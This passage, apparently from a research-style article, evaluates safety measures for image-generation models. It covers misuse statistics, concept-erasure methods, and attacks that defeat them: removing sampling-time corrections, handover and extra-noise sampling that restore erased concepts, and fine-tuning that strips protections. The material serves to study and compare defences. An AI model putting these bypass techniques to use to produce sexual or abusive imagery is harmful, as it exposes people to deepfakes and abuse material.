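Switching off the filter did not change the network, which could already draw the blocked pictures. The sampling-time methods can also be removed without changing the network. SLD without its safety correction is ordinary classifier-free guidance, and the sampling loop still runs without the Safe Denoiser's repulsion or the limits set by barrier functions. Consensus sampling requires running several models, but a user can run just one. Mosaic blends in copies with edited weights, but it keeps the unedited base model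 as one of its parts.

Removing the safeguard does not expose material that the published weights never contained. If a company published CPR's safe model but kept the store of private photographs to itself, users who removed the mixing rule would still have no access to the photographs. CP-k lacks this protection because each of its models may have memorised works from its own share of the data.

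### Hosted services

On a hosted service, the operator runs the sampler and users only send requests. OpenAI released DALL-E 2 this way in April 2022. The company filtered the training data, the prompts and the finished images, required users to register, and suspended suspicious accounts. Researchers still got some explicit images out of the model, but Kamachee and colleagues know of no evidence that people used it at scale to make sexual images of particular people.

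Whoever hosts a model can also repair its safeguard for all its users at once. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with open-weight models, whose developers can't recall the weights or make users install an update.

Hosting helps only if the operator uses this control. In late December 2025, people began using the image-editing feature of Grok, xAI's hosted model, to make sexual images of others without their consent. Grok generated up to 7,751 sexualised images an hour, according to Kamachee and colleagues.

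Many apps combine the two arrangements by running an open-weight model on the operator's servers, where the operator can change the sampler but users can't. Some operators offer "nudifier" apps, which turn ordinary photographs of people into fake nudes.

### Evidence of misuse

Modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material, according to a November 2025 update to the first *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2025). The US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children received 4,700 reports involving generative AI in 2023 and 67,000 in 2024. These totals also include related offences such as grooming guides and don't separate open-weight models from hosted ones.

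Much of the misuse involves fine-tuned versions rather than the original models. Civitai, the main site for sharing such versions, banned models of real people in May 2025. Users then archived more than 5,000 of the banned models and uploaded them to Hugging Face, where some stayed up for nearly five months despite requests to remove them. Banning a model from a platform can make it harder to find but doesn't delete the copies people already have.

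Kamachee and colleagues also used Civitai to study whether filtering the training data reduces misuse. For each of three generations of Stable Diffusion, they counted the fine-tuned models tagged as explicit.

| Version | Adult content in training data | Explicit models | Explicit models per other model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1 | Largely unfiltered | 37,075 | 0.49 |
| Stable Diffusion 2 | Filtered out | 186 | 0.20 |
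| Stable Diffusion XL | Not disclosed | 19,015 | 0.69 |

Version 2 has only 0.5 percent as many explicit models as version 1, but this overstates the effect of filtering. The ratios imply about 76,000 non-explicit models for version 1 and about 900 for version 2, so people built far fewer models overall on version 2. The ratio of explicit to non-explicit models fell by about 60 percent. Filtering may also be part of why version 2 was unpopular overall, since some users said they had abandoned it because it couldn't produce explicit images. Others complained that it was bad at depicting celebrities and imitating artists' styles. Kamachee and colleagues acknowledge that changes in the network or in users' tastes may have contributed.

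A developer's claim to have filtered its training data does not guarantee that people won't use its model to make explicit content. Alibaba reported filtering all the training data for its video model Wan 2.1, yet the Wan 2 family accounted for 62 percent of the explicit video models that Kamachee and colleagues found on Civitai and an archive of the site.

### What a removable default still prevents

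A safeguard that users can remove still protects people who don't want to remove it. Schramowski and colleagues found that innocent prompts of the form "[country] body" can produce nudity, and SLD's strong preset prevented most of it. A company that builds a children's drawing app on an open-weight model would want such a safeguard switched on, and with a good default it doesn't have to design its own.

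A default safeguard also stops some deliberate misuse. Bengio and colleagues expect that many users will lack the skill or incentive to remove safeguards, though highly motivated users remain a concern. Kamachee and colleagues add that many people who make sexual deepfakes are teenagers with little technical skill, so even small obstacles matter. They compare this to online piracy, where one study found that removing links to pirated material from search results raised legal sales by 11 to 14 percent.

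The comparison only partly fits, because hiding a link makes the search harder for everyone. With a safeguard, one skilled person can remove it and share the result as a ready-made program, which others then only need to find. A removable default safeguard therefore works best when platforms also take down the versions without it, as Kamachee and colleagues recommend.

### ESD: training a model to imitate negative guidance

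Developers can make removal harder by building the protection into the weights. ESD, the erasure method that Rohit Gandikota and colleagues introduced in 2023, does this with negative guidance. It starts with two copies of a model, keeps one frozen and trains the other. When the prompt names the unwanted concept, the second copy learns to output

target = prediction without prompt − η × (prediction with concept − prediction without prompt)

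Both predictions on the right-hand side come from the frozen copy, and η sets the strength. The target is what negative guidance with w = −η would give, but ESD computes it during training. The developer doesn't need pictures of the concept, because the model generates the noisy training images itself.

Suppose the concept is "a snowy field" and the frozen copy predicts noise of 0.5 for a pixel without a prompt and 0.2 with the prompt, as in the first example of classifier-free guidance. With η = 1, the target is 0.5 − (0.2 − 0.5) = 0.8. If a user later asks for a snowy field at guidance strength 3, and the prediction without a prompt is still 0.5, the guided prediction is 0.5 + 3 × (0.8 − 0.5) = 1.4. Guidance now pushes the image away from snow, so the estimated clean pixel is −0.30, a dark grey, whereas the original model gave 1.05, beyond pure white.

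If a developer erases a concept by editing the model's weights, the sampling loop contains no correction for a user to delete. But this helps only if the developer never publishes the unedited weights. Erasing nudity from Stable Diffusion 1.4 today would not affect the copies people downloaded years ago.

### Avoiding a concept or destroying it

A model may still be able to draw a concept that has been erased from it. In *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025) distinguish between avoidance, where the model avoids the concept when a prompt names it but could still draw it in other circumstances, and destruction, where the model becomes unlikely to draw the concept whatever the input.

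They erased ten objects, such as churches and golf balls, and three artists' styles from Stable Diffusion 1.4, then tried to bring them back in several ways:

- **Optimised input:** they searched for an input that would make the edited model draw the concept.
- **Handover:** the original model performed the first 5 of 50 denoising steps, and the edited model finished the image.
- **Extra noise:** they added more noise than usual after each step and kept the best of several attempts.

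The table shows how often a classifier recognised the erased concept, in percent. The last column shows how often it recognised other concepts that the model was supposed to keep.

| Method | Concept named in prompt | Optimised input | Handover | Extra noise | Other concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4 | 71.2 | 42.7 | 21.9 | 75.0 |
| ESD-x | 3.6 | 65.9 | 37.8 | 30.7 | 71.3 |
| ESD-u | 1.0 | 31.8 | 32.5 | 27.7 | 70.4 |
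| STEREO | 0.0 | 6.3 | 3.2 | 1.1 | 52.8 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.1 | 2.7 | 52.2 |

UCE and ESD-x change only the layers that connect the prompt to the image, while ESD-u changes weights elsewhere in the network. Gradient ascent trains the model to get worse at drawing the concept. All five methods appear to work when the prompt simply names the concept, but UCE, ESD-x and ESD-u mostly make the model avoid it. STEREO and gradient ascent come closer to destroying the concept, but they also damage other concepts much more.

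The extra-noise test changes only the sampler, so whoever runs the sampler can sometimes also undo the effect of a change to the weights. With ESD-x, even a standard random sampler brought the erased concept back in about 20 percent of images.

The distinction between avoidance and destruction isn't sharp. When the original model performed ten steps instead of five, the concept returned in 21 percent of STEREO's images. Lu and colleagues tested 13 concepts, but no harmful ones and no abstract ones such as violence.

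### Safety after harmless fine-tuning

People often fine-tune a model for innocent reasons, such as adapting it to a new art style or language. Alam, Saadi and colleagues (2025), in *SPQR*, tested whether this weakens safety. They fine-tuned models protected by 11 different methods on harmless data and measured how often the models produced harmful images before and after. Their robustness score is

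robustness = 1 / (1 + e^Δ)

where Δ is the change in the percentage of harmful images. A score of 0.5 means no change, and a higher score means that the model became safer. Solving the formula for Δ gives the size of the change, shown here for ESD on Stable Diffusion 1.5.

| Harmless fine-tuning | Robustness | Implied change in harmful images |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday photographs, all weights | 0.684 | −0.8 percentage points |
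| Everyday photographs, small add-on only | 0.950 | −2.9 points |
| Captions in four other languages, all weights | 0.291 | +0.9 points |

These changes are small, although *SPQR* describes a "general safety collapse". Based on ESD's safety score, about 6.4 percent of its images were harmful before fine-tuning, and training on other languages would have raised this to about 7.3 percent. AdvUnlearn got worse by about 1.7 points after fine-tuning on everyday photographs.

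The damage was greater on adversarial prompts. On Ring-A-Bell, the scores after the same fine-tuning imply that ESD became 3.9 points less safe and AdvUnlearn 4.5 points less safe. RECE became about one point safer. The robustness score measures only the change in safety, so a model that was unsafe before fine-tuning can still score well.

### SafeDiffusion-R1: rewarding safer images

ESD trains a model to match a fixed formula. *SafeDiffusion-R1* instead has the model generate several images for each prompt during training, scores them, and makes those that score above the group's average more likely.

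The score, like the CLIP score, normally compares the embeddings of the image and the prompt. For an unsafe prompt, this would reward unsafe images, so the method first moves the prompt's embedding towards safety:

new prompt embedding = prompt embedding + 0.5 × safe direction

It then rescales the result to length 1. The safe direction points from the average embedding of some unsafe phrases to the average embedding of some safe ones.

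Suppose embeddings have two coordinates, the safe direction is (1, 0), and an explicit prompt has the embedding (−0.6, 0.8). Without adjustment, an explicit image at the same point would score 1.00, and a clothed version at (0, 1) would score 0.80. With the adjusted prompt embedding, about (−0.12, 0.99), the explicit image scores 0.87 and the clothed one 0.99. The model therefore learns to draw the clothed version for the explicit prompt.

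On the I2P prompts, the main version reduced NudeNet's detections of exposed body parts from 646 to 31, and the share of inappropriate images from 48.9 to 18.1 percent. A second version, built with only unsafe phrases, reduced the detections to 15 but left 33.4 percent of the images inappropriate. The paper's abstract gives the better figure from each version, although neither version achieved both.

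The main version also improved from 42.1 to 47.8 percent on a test of complex prompts, but its FID worsened from 37.4 to 52.3. *SafeDiffusion-R1* attributes the worse FID mainly to training on generated images.

The protection held with all nine samplers tested, so a user can't undo it just by choosing a different standard sampler. The main experiments did not include further fine-tuning, which is the more serious threat from someone who has the weights.

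### Patronus: resisting deliberate fine-tuning

In the 2025 update, Bengio and colleagues report that fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples can reverse attempts to make AI models unlearn harmful abilities. *PATRONUS* (Li, Pang and colleagues, 2025) presents a defence against this kind of attack.

Patronus changes two parts of Stable Diffusion. The first is the decoder, which turns the model's compressed code into a picture. Patronus trains the decoder to return an almost blank picture when the code represents something unsafe. This works like an output filter, but it is built into a component that the model can't produce pictures without.

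The second part is the diffusion network. Patronus trains both parts to withstand fine-tuning by simulating an attacker:

1. Fine-tune a temporary copy on unsafe images for a few steps.
2. Measure how well the copy can now produce unsafe images.
3. Adjust the real model so that the same fine-tuning would work less well.
4. Train on harmless images as well, to preserve ordinary quality.

In the main test, the attackers trained on 200 captioned unsafe images. ESD failed after one or two training iterations, and SafeGen, another weight-editing method, failed after about ten. Patronus began to let some unsafe images through only when the attackers had about 2,000 examples and 500 iterations.

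This makes an attack harder but still feasible. Friedrich and colleagues trained each of their models for 100,000 steps, so 500 steps is still far less work than training a model from scratch. Li and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can stop an attacker with unlimited data and computing power. They also focused on pornography, so Patronus would need new training data for other harms. Like ESD, Patronus gives little protection when an unprotected version of the same model is already public.

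### Filtering the training data

A developer can also try to keep the model from learning unsafe content. In Friedrich and colleagues' tests, removing the unsafe images, which made up 1.2 percent of the original dataset, lowered the share of unsafe outputs from 20.6 to 16.6 percent.

Li and colleagues found a similar reduction for Stable Diffusion in tests with human judges. They made five images for each sexual prompt in I2P and counted the prompt as a success if any of the five was unsafe. The success rate was 40 percent for version 1.4 and 32 percent for version 2.1, which was trained on filtered data.

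The share of unsafe outputs depends on the proportion of unsafe images in the training data, not their number. The same 96,000 unsafe images led to 26.2 percent unsafe outputs in a dataset of one million images, but 20.6 percent in one of almost eight million. Nudity and sexual content in the outputs rose clearly with the proportion of unsafe training images, but hate and self-harm showed no significant relationship with it. Friedrich and colleagues suggest that a model has to be trained on nudity to draw it well, whereas an image can be hateful because of how it combines ordinary things.

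The table compares filtering with the methods that change the weights after training. ESD and Patronus went through the same test, but the other two were tested with different prompts and judges, so their figures aren't directly comparable.

| Protection | Unsafe results, before → after | FID, before → after | Effect of further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 40 → 9 percent | 23.4 → 23.7 | Failed after one or two harmful iterations |
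| Patronus | 40 → 3 percent | 23.4 → 23.6 | Held until about 500 harmful iterations |
| SafeDiffusion-R1, main version | 48.9 → 18.1 percent | 37.4 → 52.3 | Not in the main tests |
| Data filtering | 20.6 → 16.6 percent | 27.9 → 28.1 | Rose to 25.3 percent after harmless training |

Data filtering has the smallest effect in the table, and harmless fine-tuning more than cancelled it. But fine-tuning also made the models trained on unsafe images less safe, by 4.4 to 6.0 points, so the filtered model stayed safer than the one trained on the most unsafe images. The gap between them shrank from 9.8 to 6.9 points.

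The 2026 safety report cites research in which filtering prevented harmful fine-tuning ten times more effectively than defences added after training. That result may not hold for images. Bengio and colleagues note in their 2025 update that filtering seems to work better against complex abilities, such as helping to develop weapons, than against simple ones, such as writing offensive text. Drawing a nude is probably closer to a simple ability, and Kamachee and colleagues expect that enough fine-tuning can always teach a filtered model to do it.
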